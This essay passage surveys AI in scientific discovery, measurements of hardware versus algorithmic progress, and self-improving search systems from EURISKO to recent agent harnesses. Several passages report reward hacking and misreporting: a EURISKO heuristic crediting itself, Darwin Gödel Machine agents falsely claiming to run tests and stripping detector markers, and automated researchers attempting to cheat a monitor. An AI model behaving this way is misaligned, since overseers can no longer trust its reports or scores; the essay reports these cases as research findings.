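A crystal that is stable in a calculation may still be impossible to make, useless or nearly identical to a known material. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri (2024) examined part of the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known materials, and some contained very rare radioactive elements. Google DeepMind stood by the work and noted that other laboratories had independently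 made 736 of the structures. Those crystals are good evidence that GNoME's predictions can be right, but the laboratories made them without its help.

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, uses robots to try to make predicted materials. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that it made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. For 35 of them, the successful recipes came from models trained on published recipes, which suggested what to mix and how hot to heat it. A program that learned from failed attempts found recipes for the other six. Like the models, this program used prior knowledge, in its case from chemical theory.

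Other chemists soon disputed the results. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The A-Lab identified its products with a program that interpreted how they scattered X-rays. The critics argued that in about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the program had probably mistaken a known material for the predicted compound. Both contain the same atoms, but in the known material two kinds of atom are mixed at random over the same positions, while in the predicted compound they are arranged in a regular order.

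Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, replied that its purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better. This is a reasonable defence of the robots, but it does not support the claim of novelty. As with the transaction scheduler that skipped most of its work, a weak evaluator had counted failures as successes, and running the laboratory faster would only have produced more of these false successes.

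### More ideas than laboratories can test

AI models can now reduce the number of laboratory tests by proposing better candidates. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models can design proteins that bind to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose which to test. According to UA.News, about 11% of the designs bound their targets.

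At that rate, a laboratory that tests 20 designs has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. A random protein would almost never bind, so this is a strong example of a learned prior guiding the search. AlphaFold and similar models had already shown how much laboratory work such a prior can save. But binding is only an early requirement for a drug, and the later tests in animals and patients take just as long as before.

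A survey published in September 2026 suggests that many scientists already have this problem. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues asked 637 scientists in the US and the UK how AI had affected their work. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall adds in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. The survey recruited scientists through online panels, so it may overrepresent frequent AI users, and the answers are the scientists' impressions rather than counts.

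A longer list of hypotheses is still useful if scientists can tell which ones to test first, but otherwise the extra hypotheses remain untested. Checking the AI's work also takes time. Among scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

Robots could shorten the queue, but so far only for some kinds of work. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds automated research systems, told Hall that the experiments laboratories can automate are mostly some of those in chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate.

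## How much past progress came from hardware and how much from algorithms

The cleanest way to separate the effect of faster hardware from that of better algorithms is to run old programs on new machines and new programs on old machines, then compare both with the old programs on the old machines. Researchers can do this because many old programs and some old computers still run, but nobody can repeat the drug searches of the 1950s with modern robots.

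### Old logic solvers on a new computer

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran this test on SAT solvers, the kind of program that settled the Pythagorean triples problem. They ran three old and three new solvers on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz processor and on a 2019 computer, giving each solver 15 minutes per problem on 200 problems.

| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
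|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |

New solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, while old solvers on the new computer solved 80, which gives algorithms a slight lead. The lead disappears if we count the problems that at least one solver in each group could solve, because both groups then total 124.

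Dividing the total gain between hardware and algorithms is harder. The old solvers averaged 53 problems on the old computer, and the new solvers averaged 191 on the new one, a gain of 138. The new computer alone added 27 and the new solvers alone added 41. The other 70 problems, about half the gain, needed both. Hardware's share of the gain is therefore 20% if we upgrade the computer first and 70% if we upgrade the solvers first.

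Some of this overlap comes from counting solved problems instead of measuring time. If a problem takes 100 times too long, two tenfold speed-ups together will solve it, but neither will alone. Some solvers also seem to depend on newer hardware. MapleSat was the best of the six on the 2019 computer but the worst of the new solvers on the 1999 computer, and Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it for modern machines.

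The result also depends on the choice of old solvers. Two others, from 1998 and 2000, solved only 9 and 19 problems even on the 2019 computer. If they had represented the old generation, the comparison would have clearly favored algorithms.

### Twenty years of integer programming

A linear program is a problem of finding the quantities that give the lowest cost within certain limits, such as the cheapest mix of foods that supplies enough of every nutrient. In an integer program, some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of planes an airline sends, so the solver has to search through many combinations.

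Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, measured speed-ups instead of counting solved problems. They isolated the effect of hardware by running one old program on both an 870 MHz Pentium III and a modern processor, which was about 20 times as fast. They isolated the effect of algorithms by running solvers from 2000–2003 and 2017–2020 on the same modern computer, using the fastest solver from each period for each problem.

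| | Linear programs | Integer programs |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that both generations solved within 24 hours | 56 of 60 | 105 of 339 |
| Speed-up from hardware | 20 | 20 |
| Speed-up from algorithms | 9 | 50 |
| Total speed-up | 180 | 1,000 |
| Algorithms' share, counted in doublings | 42% | 57% |

The last row is in doublings because speed-ups multiply. For integer programs, the 50-fold speed-up from algorithms is 5.6 doublings and the 20-fold speed-up from hardware is 4.3, so algorithms supplied somewhat more than half of the total.

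Much of the improvement came from searching less. On one integer program, an old solver explored 687,056 branches and a new one explored 915, a reduction by a factor of about 750 (9.6 bits). Running the new solver on a new machine instead of the old solver on an old machine cut the total time by a factor of 13,700. Dividing that by the reduction in branches leaves a factor of about 18, which is close to the speed-up from hardware.

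The average of 50 leaves out the hardest cases. In one collection of 240 integer programs, no old solver could solve 149, even with 24 hours on the modern computer. The new solvers typically solved these in under two minutes. No one knows how long the old solvers would have needed, so any speed-up for these problems depends on an arbitrary choice. If a failed solver is counted as finishing at the time limit, the average speed-up for the collection is 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit.

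Faster hardware would not have enabled the old solvers to solve most of these problems. With 24 hours instead of two, and so twelve times the computation, they solved only 14 more. Koch and colleagues observe that a problem almost always first becomes solvable because of a new algorithm, and that hardware contributes more after that.

The comparison may overstate the role of algorithms for two reasons. Developers have tuned recent solvers on these same collections of problems. The new solvers could also use eight processor cores at once, while most of the old ones could use only one. This gain counts as algorithmic in the comparison, although it required both new chips and redesigned programs.

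Progress has continued since 2020. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined speed-up for integer programs since the early 2000s at a factor of between a thousand and a million. None of the leading solvers for linear programs used graphics processors in 2020, but solvers now increasingly use them.

### Chess engines at different strengths

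Chess programs have a long record and a common rating scale. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern engine Stockfish can match Deep Blue, IBM's 1997 supercomputer, on a 100 MHz home computer from 1994. The same analysis estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of about 100, equivalent to ten years of hardware progress.

The saving in computation depends on how well the engines have to play. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano gives a made-up example in which a new engine beats an old one with 1% of the old hardware, a hundredfold saving. But the old engine might need 10,000 times as much computation to beat the new one running on modern hardware. Both figures would be correct, but the second also includes changes that adapted the new engine to larger computers and help little on small ones.

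A commenter on Christiano's post estimated that algorithms supplied about 70% of recent progress and hardware 30%. The commenter assumed that Stockfish gained 700 rating points on fixed hardware over eight years and that faster computers added 375. But the commenter also put the hardware improvement at 400-fold and the gain at 70 points per doubling, which implies about 605 points from hardware and a nearly even split. The 70 points is a typical value, as a doubling adds about 300 points when an engine has very little computing power and about 30 after ten more doublings.

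### Why problem size changes the answer

The split between hardware and algorithmic gains can change even if nobody alters the programs being compared. Suppose an old method takes n² steps on a problem of size n, and a new one takes n log₂ n steps.

| Size n | n² | n log n | Advantage of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | about 10,000 | about 100-fold |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 | about 20,000,000 | about 50,000-fold |

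If hardware became 20 times as fast over the same period, algorithms accounted for about 61% of the doublings in speed at size 1,000 and 78% at size 1,000,000. If each step of the new method took 200 times as long as a step of the old one, the new method would be half as fast at size 1,000 but still 250 times as fast at size 1,000,000.

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson, 2021) surveyed 113 families of algorithms from textbooks and research papers. At a problem size of 1,000, 18% of the families had improved faster than hardware, compared with 30% at a million and 43% at a billion. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, and 14% had improved enormously.

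Sherry and Thompson's survey compared how the number of steps grows with problem size in the worst case. It therefore misses much of the progress in SAT solvers and integer programming, where developers found many tricks that help on typical problems without changing the worst case. The survey shows how uneven progress in algorithms has been, but it probably understates the practical gains.

### What small language models gained

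Language model algorithms are more efficient when training takes less computation to reach the same performance. Researchers often measure performance by loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated from hundreds of published models that better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

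The computation used for training also grew by a factor of about ten million over roughly the same period. By these figures, algorithms supplied about 14 doublings and computation about 23. Much of the growth in computation came from buying more chips, not just faster ones.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They ran ablation experiments on a small Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with 3.6 million parameters. In each experiment, they replaced one modern component with an older one, tried several learning rates, and measured how much more computation the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

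| Modern component | Saving in training computation |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| A better rule for updating the parameters | 1.67-fold |
| A better way to represent the order of tokens | 1.44-fold |
| A better function inside each layer | 1.17-fold |
| A better schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05-fold |

These gains cannot simply be multiplied together. Gundlach and colleagues also built a Transformer with four old components at once. Based on the separate experiments, it should have needed 3.55 times as much computation, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. The researchers suggest that an old component works worse among new ones than it did in its original design, so replacing one component at a time exaggerates the value of each improvement.

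They also compared a Transformer with all its modern components to an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and updates a stored memory. At this small scale, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. Even with generous estimates for improvements they did not test, the total gain was less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

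Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. No model can predict text perfectly, so they looked at how quickly the avoidable part of the loss shrank. It fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for Transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs, where C is the training computation. Ten times as much computation therefore removes about 19% of the avoidable loss for a Transformer and 14% for an LSTM.

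This small difference accumulates. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at the first loss they compared and 29-fold at a lower one, and they calculated that it would keep growing up to the computing budgets of 2023. A second improvement also depends on scale. Around 2020, a common recipe was to use extra computation mostly for larger models. A 2022 recipe, known as Chinchilla, increased model size and training data in equal proportion, which saves more computation as budgets grow.

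| Source of the gain at 2023 budgets | Factor | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Most of the inventions therefore account for only about a tenth of the gain, measured in doublings. The group estimates that at a training budget of 10^16 operations, algorithms improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would give.

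The total is much less certain than the experimental results, because the 2023 compute budgets were roughly 100,000 times larger than those of the largest experiments. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, though the two improvements that depend on scale supplied most of the gain throughout this range. The total is also uncertain because the LSTMs might have done better with more careful tuning.

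The choice of reference method can determine whether algorithms seem to be improving. Suppose a company trains the same type of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with a larger budget, without inventing anything new. This design activates only part of the network for each token, so it needs about half the computation of an ordinary Transformer at any scale. The company's algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind at each new budget, but it stays at twofold when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

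### A 700-fold fall since GPT-2

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match the loss of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700 between that year and 2026. This is about 2.5-fold a year, which seems to conflict with slow progress at small scale. They put the small-scale rate in Gundlach and colleagues' work at 1.5-fold a year, which would give only about 17-fold over seven years.

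Both can be true because they cover different improvements. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs, the largest item in the table above, cannot have contributed to the 700. Gundlach and colleagues only covered inventions up to 2023 and did not test the choice of training data. Some researchers think better data is the main source of recent progress. GPT-2 also had 1.5 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the largest model in the experiments, so matching it may benefit from improvements that barely help a tiny model.

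The unit may differ too, because Cunningham and colleagues express the 700-fold fall as training time, and a program that uses its chips more efficiently can finish sooner without performing fewer operations. They give the figure in a footnote without a source or breakdown, so readers cannot tell how much each of these differences matters. The figure is good evidence that training a model to reach an old target now takes much less time, but not that a new, more capable model benefits by the same factor.

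### Can anyone divide a joint gain?

If an algorithm helps more on a larger computer, part of the gain belongs to neither alone. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model's capability is

capability = T × the smaller of A and T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training computation. If both start at 10, the capability is 100. Doubling A alone leaves it at 100, doubling T alone raises it to 200, and doubling both raises it to 400. Algorithms deserve none of the credit if they improve first and half of it if they improve second.

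Real progress is less extreme, since Transformers beat LSTMs even at small scale. But their advantage grows with scale from about eightfold to several hundredfold, and a developer with a small budget cannot get the larger gain just by adopting the algorithm. The share of progress that came from algorithms therefore has no definite value, though we can still determine how much compute a particular algorithm saves at a particular budget.

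Computation also helps people find algorithms. Researchers may need a large experiment to notice an improvement that works only at large scale. Chess engines have used large numbers of games and exhaustive analysis of endings to produce knowledge that engines later use on much smaller machines. Christiano wanted to exclude such knowledge from the comparison if producing it took more computation than people could afford in the old engine's day. Counting it as pure software progress would ignore the hardware used to produce it.

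This dependence may partly reflect what researchers chose to work on. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers expected ever larger budgets and had little reason to look for methods that work especially well on small ones. If their supply of chips had been fixed, they might have found different algorithms that made better use of those chips.

The tests with old and new machines cannot settle this. Running a 2019 solver on a 1999 computer shows how useful later ideas are on old hardware, but the solver's developers had twenty years of faster machines to test those ideas on. Without those machines, they might have found fewer of the ideas. They would also have had good reason to tune their solvers for a 467 MHz processor, and MapleSat might then have solved more than the 77 problems it did solve on it.

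## Programs that rewrite their own search rules

People wrote nearly all the solvers, chess engines and training methods whose progress researchers have measured. A program that improved its own heuristics might search better and so find further improvements. This would continue only if the improvements did not become too hard to find. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, began building such programs in the 1970s, and several groups have revived the idea with language models.

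### How AM reached the prime numbers

Lenat described the Automated Mathematician, or AM, in his 1976 doctoral thesis. AM looked for interesting concepts and conjectures but did not prove theorems. It started from about 115 simple concepts, such as sets, lists and equality, each defined by a short Lisp program.

AM kept an agenda of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or making it more general, and always worked on the task with the highest interest rating. About 240 heuristics determined how it carried out tasks, how it rated them and when it added new ones. It reached the prime numbers in four steps:

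1. AM had a test for whether two lists were equal. Few pairs of lists passed, so a heuristic suggested a looser test. The new test accepted any two lists of the same length, which gave AM the equivalent of whole numbers.
2. Operations on lists then became arithmetic. For example, pairing every item in one list with every item in another amounts to multiplication.
3. Another heuristic suggested running an interesting operation backwards. Multiplication run backwards gives a number's divisors.
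4. A further heuristic suggested looking at extreme cases, so AM collected numbers with very few divisors. Those with exactly two are the primes.

AM then found that each number it tried was a product of primes in only one way, and that even numbers seemed to be sums of two primes. Mathematicians already knew the first pattern as the fundamental theorem of arithmetic and the second as Goldbach's conjecture.

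After this, AM found less and less of interest. Lenat had written its heuristics with sets in mind, and many were too general to be much use for numbers. AM could create new concepts but not new heuristics for working with them.

### What Lisp contributed

In 1984, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna questioned whether the published description explained the success of Lenat's program AM. Lenat had described a very simple control loop and hundreds of separate rules, but some of the rules were mixed into the control program. Others used undefined terms, such as "structurally similar". One rule also raised the priority of anything the user had recently mentioned, so Lenat could have steered the program. Ritchie and Hanna concluded that unexplained procedures might have done much of the work.

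Lenat and John Seely Brown replied in the same year that the choice of language explained much of AM's success. In Lisp, a program can test whether two lists are equal by checking two conditions:

- The first items are equal.
- The rest of the lists are equal, by the same test.

Without the first condition, the test only checks whether the lists have the same length. A program that deletes one of the two conditions at random therefore has an even chance of arriving at the idea of number. Lenat and Brown conceded that any system that generated enough short Lisp programs would produce some that a person could read as mathematics. They considered this a useful property and suggested looking for other languages in which short random programs tend to be meaningful.

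Their reply supports the set-up view, because the person who chose Lisp had made the important concepts short and easy to reach. It can also explain why AM slowed down. Suppose one in ten edits to a short definition is useful. If a longer definition needs four such edits at once, only about one attempt in 10,000 succeeds.

### EURISKO edits its own heuristics

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, stored heuristics in the same form as concepts, so its heuristics could modify each other. By Lenat's account, this produced nothing good for the first five years. Heuristics written in ordinary Lisp were long, and a small change usually broke them. Lenat then switched to a language that divided each heuristic into many small parts, such as the conditions for using it and the actions to take. After that, changing one part usually produced another meaningful heuristic.

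EURISKO became famous through Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships under long, complicated rules. The program designed fleets, simulated battles between them and used the results to revise both the designs and its heuristics. In 1981 it won the US championship with 96 ships, most of them stationary and lightly armoured, with many small weapons. The organisers changed the rules, but EURISKO found that a fleet could destroy its own ships, which let it keep much the same strategy and win again in 1982. When the organisers said they would end the competition if EURISKO won a third time, Lenat withdrew the program.

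Lenat had helped by regularly checking the program's work, deleting heuristics that looked bad and rewarding those that looked good. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and EURISKO 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. The victories show that a program with an evaluator that takes little compute can find strategies that experienced players miss. Finding out how much the edited heuristics contributed would require comparing EURISKO with a version whose heuristics could not change.

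EURISKO gave each heuristic a score that rose when the heuristic helped to find something valuable. The program created one heuristic that did nothing but look for valuable new concepts and add its own name to the list of discoverers. Its score rose almost to the maximum. Lenat responded by protecting a small part of the program from editing.

Lenat and Brown concluded that further progress would require a vast store of common-sense knowledge. In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project in which people wrote down such knowledge by hand. By 2017 it had taken about 2,000 person-years and contained some 24 million rules and assertions. After years of work on self-improving heuristics, Lenat had returned to a position close to Feigenbaum's. Other researchers could not easily check whether missing knowledge was what had limited EURISKO, because Lenat kept its source code private. The code turned up in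 public archives in 2023, and a programmer had it running again in 2024.

### What today's systems can and cannot change

Language models have some of the knowledge that EURISKO lacked. They have learned from a lot of code, so they can propose sensible changes to long programs, where random edits would nearly always fail.

Four recent systems can rewrite their own search rules to different degrees. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) presents a coding agent that edits its own code. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which rewrites an agent that carries out AI research tasks. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents an evolutionary system that changes its search strategy when progress stalls. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent control over almost everything except its evaluator and budget.

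| System | What can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | the agent's code, including the tools it uses to edit itself | the model, the test problems, the rule for choosing which version to edit |
| AIDE² | the research agent's search rules, memory and prompts | the models, the agent that writes the changes, the tasks, the budget per task |
| EvoX | how the system chooses earlier programs and what kind of edit it requests | the model, the evaluator, the number of attempts, the rule for when to change strategy |
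| Organon | search rules, tools, memory, coordination and the procedure for revising them | the evaluator, the number of attempts and, with few exceptions, the model |

All four systems rewrite the harness but do not change the model's parameters. They can therefore make better use of what the model learned in training, but they cannot add to it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents. Each round, it picks one, shows it a record of its failures and has it change its own code. It then tests the new version on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it still works. After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of faults in real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The improved agents also did better with other language models. But the first agent was very simple, which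 left a lot of room for improvement.

A problem like EURISKO's also appeared. Some agents falsely reported running tests, so the researchers asked the system to reduce this behaviour. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on.

### Seven rewrites in eight days

AIDE² has an inner agent that does research tasks and an outer agent that rewrites it. The outer agent reads the earlier versions of the inner agent and their grades, then rewrites the best one. The new version works on machine learning, programming-contest and agent-design tasks, with the same dollar budget per task as earlier versions. Its grade is its average score on data it never sees. If it beats every earlier version, it becomes the new starting point.

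In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven of them together raised the best grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that engineers at the company Weco had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two more runs produced only two and four accepted rewrites, so the size of the gain depends partly on luck.

The most important changes addressed familiar problems. The original agent always edited the best program so far, while the final one switches between five strategies, such as cautious edits and complete rewrites, and favours those that have done well or that it has rarely tried. The final agent also reads a short summary of its recent work instead of the full history, which made its prompts between 7 and 50 times shorter on the four later benchmarks, so the same money often paid for more attempts.

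Srikanth and colleagues tested three versions of the agent on four benchmarks that were not used in selection. The final agent matched or beat Weco's on all four. One benchmark, improving a physics-based weather model, was unlike any of the selection tasks. On it, the improved agents found nearly the same effective changes in every run, while the original agent and Weco's each found a comparable solution in at most one run out of three. The gains therefore transfer to new problems. But the version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the benchmarks, including the weather model, so the last two accepted rewrites did not help everywhere.

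The final agent also less often produced code that scored well on an isolated speed test but didn't give a similar gain in a real training program. This happened in 32% of 38 test cases, compared with 55% for the original agent and 39% for Weco's. The difference from Weco's agent is only about three cases.

Xu and colleagues point out that the budget for using the final agent excludes the eight-day run that produced it. Like training a model, the run is worthwhile only if people use the result on enough problems.

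### Is the improved agent a better improver?

The accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so the gaps between them were 4, 22, 11, 8, 16 and 22 steps. These gaps show no sign that improvements came faster as the run went on. This isn't surprising, because although the inner agent got better at research tasks, Weco's agent wrote all the changes and stayed the same throughout.

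Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They used the version from step 47 as the outer agent and compared it with Weco's agent in the same role. Each agent did three 50-step runs, all starting from the same inner agent.

| Outer agent | Average final grade | Steps to get close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Version from step 47 | 0.780 | about 20 |
| Weco's agent | 0.782 | about 40 |

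The improved agent got close to its final grade in half as many steps, but that grade was no higher. Srikanth and colleagues consider the test inconclusive because results varied too much between runs and more runs would have cost too much. Both averages are close to the 0.778 that the original run reached. Further changes to the harness may do little to raise the grade on these tasks with the same underlying model, but six runs are too few to establish that.

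The test is still the most relevant one for recursive self-improvement. An agent that scores 10% higher on research tasks is useful, but progress can speed up only if the agent also gets better at finding the next improvement.

One of the rewrites also shows how hard it is to isolate an evaluator from the agent it scores. The hidden scoring program for one task crashed if a single test case failed, and the final agent's code included a patch that prevented the crash. The patch was a legitimate repair, but code that can repair an evaluator may also be able to exploit it.

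### Changing strategy during a search

EvoX and Organon revise their search rules while working on a single problem. EvoX starts by picking earlier programs at random for the model to edit. After every ten of its 100 attempts, it checks how much the best score has risen. If progress has stalled, a language model writes a new strategy, guided by how well previous ones did. EvoX rates each strategy by the formula

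rating = rise in best score × log(1 + score at the start) ÷ √(number of attempts)

The logarithm gives more credit for gains from a higher starting score, since these are usually harder to achieve.

On one task, the system had to write a program that removes noise from a changing signal. Random choice raised the score from 0.499 to 0.530, and then the score stopped improving. EvoX first tried editing only the best program, which did not help. It then combined programs with different strengths, such as a smooth output and a fast response, and gained 0.119. Bolder redesigns later added 0.056, and final fine adjustments added 0.022. The final score was 34% higher than with random choice alone, but each gain after the 0.119 was less than half the one before.

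Liu and colleagues found that EvoX kept improving on the Heilbronn triangle problem after fixed strategies had levelled off, whichever strategy it started with. On 172 programming problems, its median score was 75.5 out of 100, compared with 56.2 for the best rival. But on some other tasks, a strong model made good progress with random choice alone, so a better strategy helped less. The comparisons also matched systems by number of attempts, not by tokens. When Oved and colleagues later counted tokens, evolutionary systems, including EvoX, lost most of their advantage over independent sampling.

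Organon can also revise how it revises itself. On one contest problem, it added a rule meant to keep the best programs, but the rule kept the five weakest. Organon found and corrected the mistake, then brought back a discarded program from which the eventual winner descended. On the circle-packing problem, rerunning a program did not always reproduce its best arrangement, so Organon began storing the arrangement itself as numbers. This ended a stretch of 17 attempts without progress.

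With the same main model and 100 attempts per problem, Organon beat EvoX and two other systems on all ten problems in a programming-contest benchmark, with an average score 20.5% above EvoX's. It also did best on three of four tasks in speeding up code for graphics processors. It did worse than EvoX on circle packing and the Heilbronn problem, where the known solutions are already very good and further gains are tiny.

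Ahmed and colleagues report that on 14 of 21 tasks, at least 70% of the improvement came after Organon's first revision. This is weak evidence that the revisions caused the improvement, because the first one typically came after only four of the 100 attempts, when nearly all the work remained. They did not test the revisions individually. Organon also starts each new task with its original rules, and they leave carrying improvements from one task to the next for future work.

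### AlphaEvolve's savings at Google

AlphaEvolve does not rewrite itself, but some of its discoveries speed up the computers and models on which it depends. Google DeepMind reported several such results in May 2025:

- A rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.
- A better way to divide up large matrix multiplications made one important piece of code 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.
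- Changes to another piece of code, used in Transformers, made it up to 32.5% faster.
- A simplified arithmetic circuit, from which AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits, was due to go into one of Google's AI chips.

AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to write its programs, so the second result is a case of AI speeding up the training of its successors. Google uses these results in practice, which makes them stronger evidence than a benchmark score.

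So far the loop is weak. A 23% speed-up cut training time by only 1% because the code accounts for a small part of training, probably about a twentieth. Halving the training time would take 69 savings of 1% each. At Google's scale, saving 0.7% of all computing is worth a lot of money, but it equals only about a hundredth of a doubling in speed.

### Can models tell which research is worth doing?

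Systems like these can test an idea within minutes or hours. When a test takes months, researchers rely more on judgement to decide which ideas to test. This judgement is a heuristic too, and a self-improving AI system would need it for any ideas it cannot test quickly.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. To get reliable labels, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and about which the researchers felt confident.

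The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Some models that do very well on other tasks, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The difference looks larger in bits. An answer that is right 77% of the time provides about 0.22 bits of information about which proposal the researchers preferred, while one that is right 60% of the time provides about 0.03. The researchers' judgement therefore provides more than seven times as much information per comparison.

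These figures are rough, because 60% of 92 pairs is only about nine more correct answers than guessing would give, and the margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points. Baig and colleagues also found that Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. They suggest that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one addresses it. That might be easy to correct. They think future models could close the gap, but three newer ones did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test. GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance, and the other two scored near chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, November 2026).

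The researchers may also share mistaken preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked better. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead measures how closely models' ideas match later research. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals using only papers available in 2025, and the benchmark compares these with papers published in 2026. The models often picked the same problems and general methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Matching human work is again an imperfect standard, since a model could have a good idea that everyone else missed. However, when experts rated the work without knowing which proposals came from AI, the AI proposals fell furthest behind the human papers on chance of success, and the proposals least like any human paper did worst.

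### Testing 150 ideas instead of choosing one

Poor judgement matters less when tests take little time and computing power. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten types of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and making up facts, in small open models. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested each method for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor, and shared the results.

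The agents improved the models on all ten problems. The improvements also appeared in tests the agents had never seen and in larger models. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150 attempts. If the scores are reliable, keeping the best of 150 provides about seven bits of selection, far more than a judge can provide by comparing two proposals. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct contest between people and AI. The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human proposals they are compared with. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap to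 a perfect score on deception, while six researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

A second experiment gives better evidence about human guidance. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well, so the agents did not need a person to tell them where to start on these problems.

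The agents did use published work. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same known technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Cao and Yang also cite research showing that models' research ideas mostly combine existing ones. Chen and colleagues tried removing the initial literature review from the sycophancy task, though only once, and the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. The agents' success therefore came from a combination of a learned prior, published knowledge and a lot of cheap testing.

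The same approach worked on a model more capable than the agents. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the agents had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The best solution needed only about 2,400 training examples. But the comparison favours the agents, because they had been improving the same score that Chen and colleagues used to judge the result.

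A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of the 1,601 methods from the main experiment. In most of these, an agent retrained the same model hoping for a luckier score. None of the attempts became a reported result. Agents that tried harder to avoid detection might succeed more often, and some kinds of bad behaviour are so new or rare that no benchmark exists for them. Without a score to improve, agents working on those would have to rely on the kind of judgement that TASTE measures.

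## What each answer implies for the limits of recursive self-improvement

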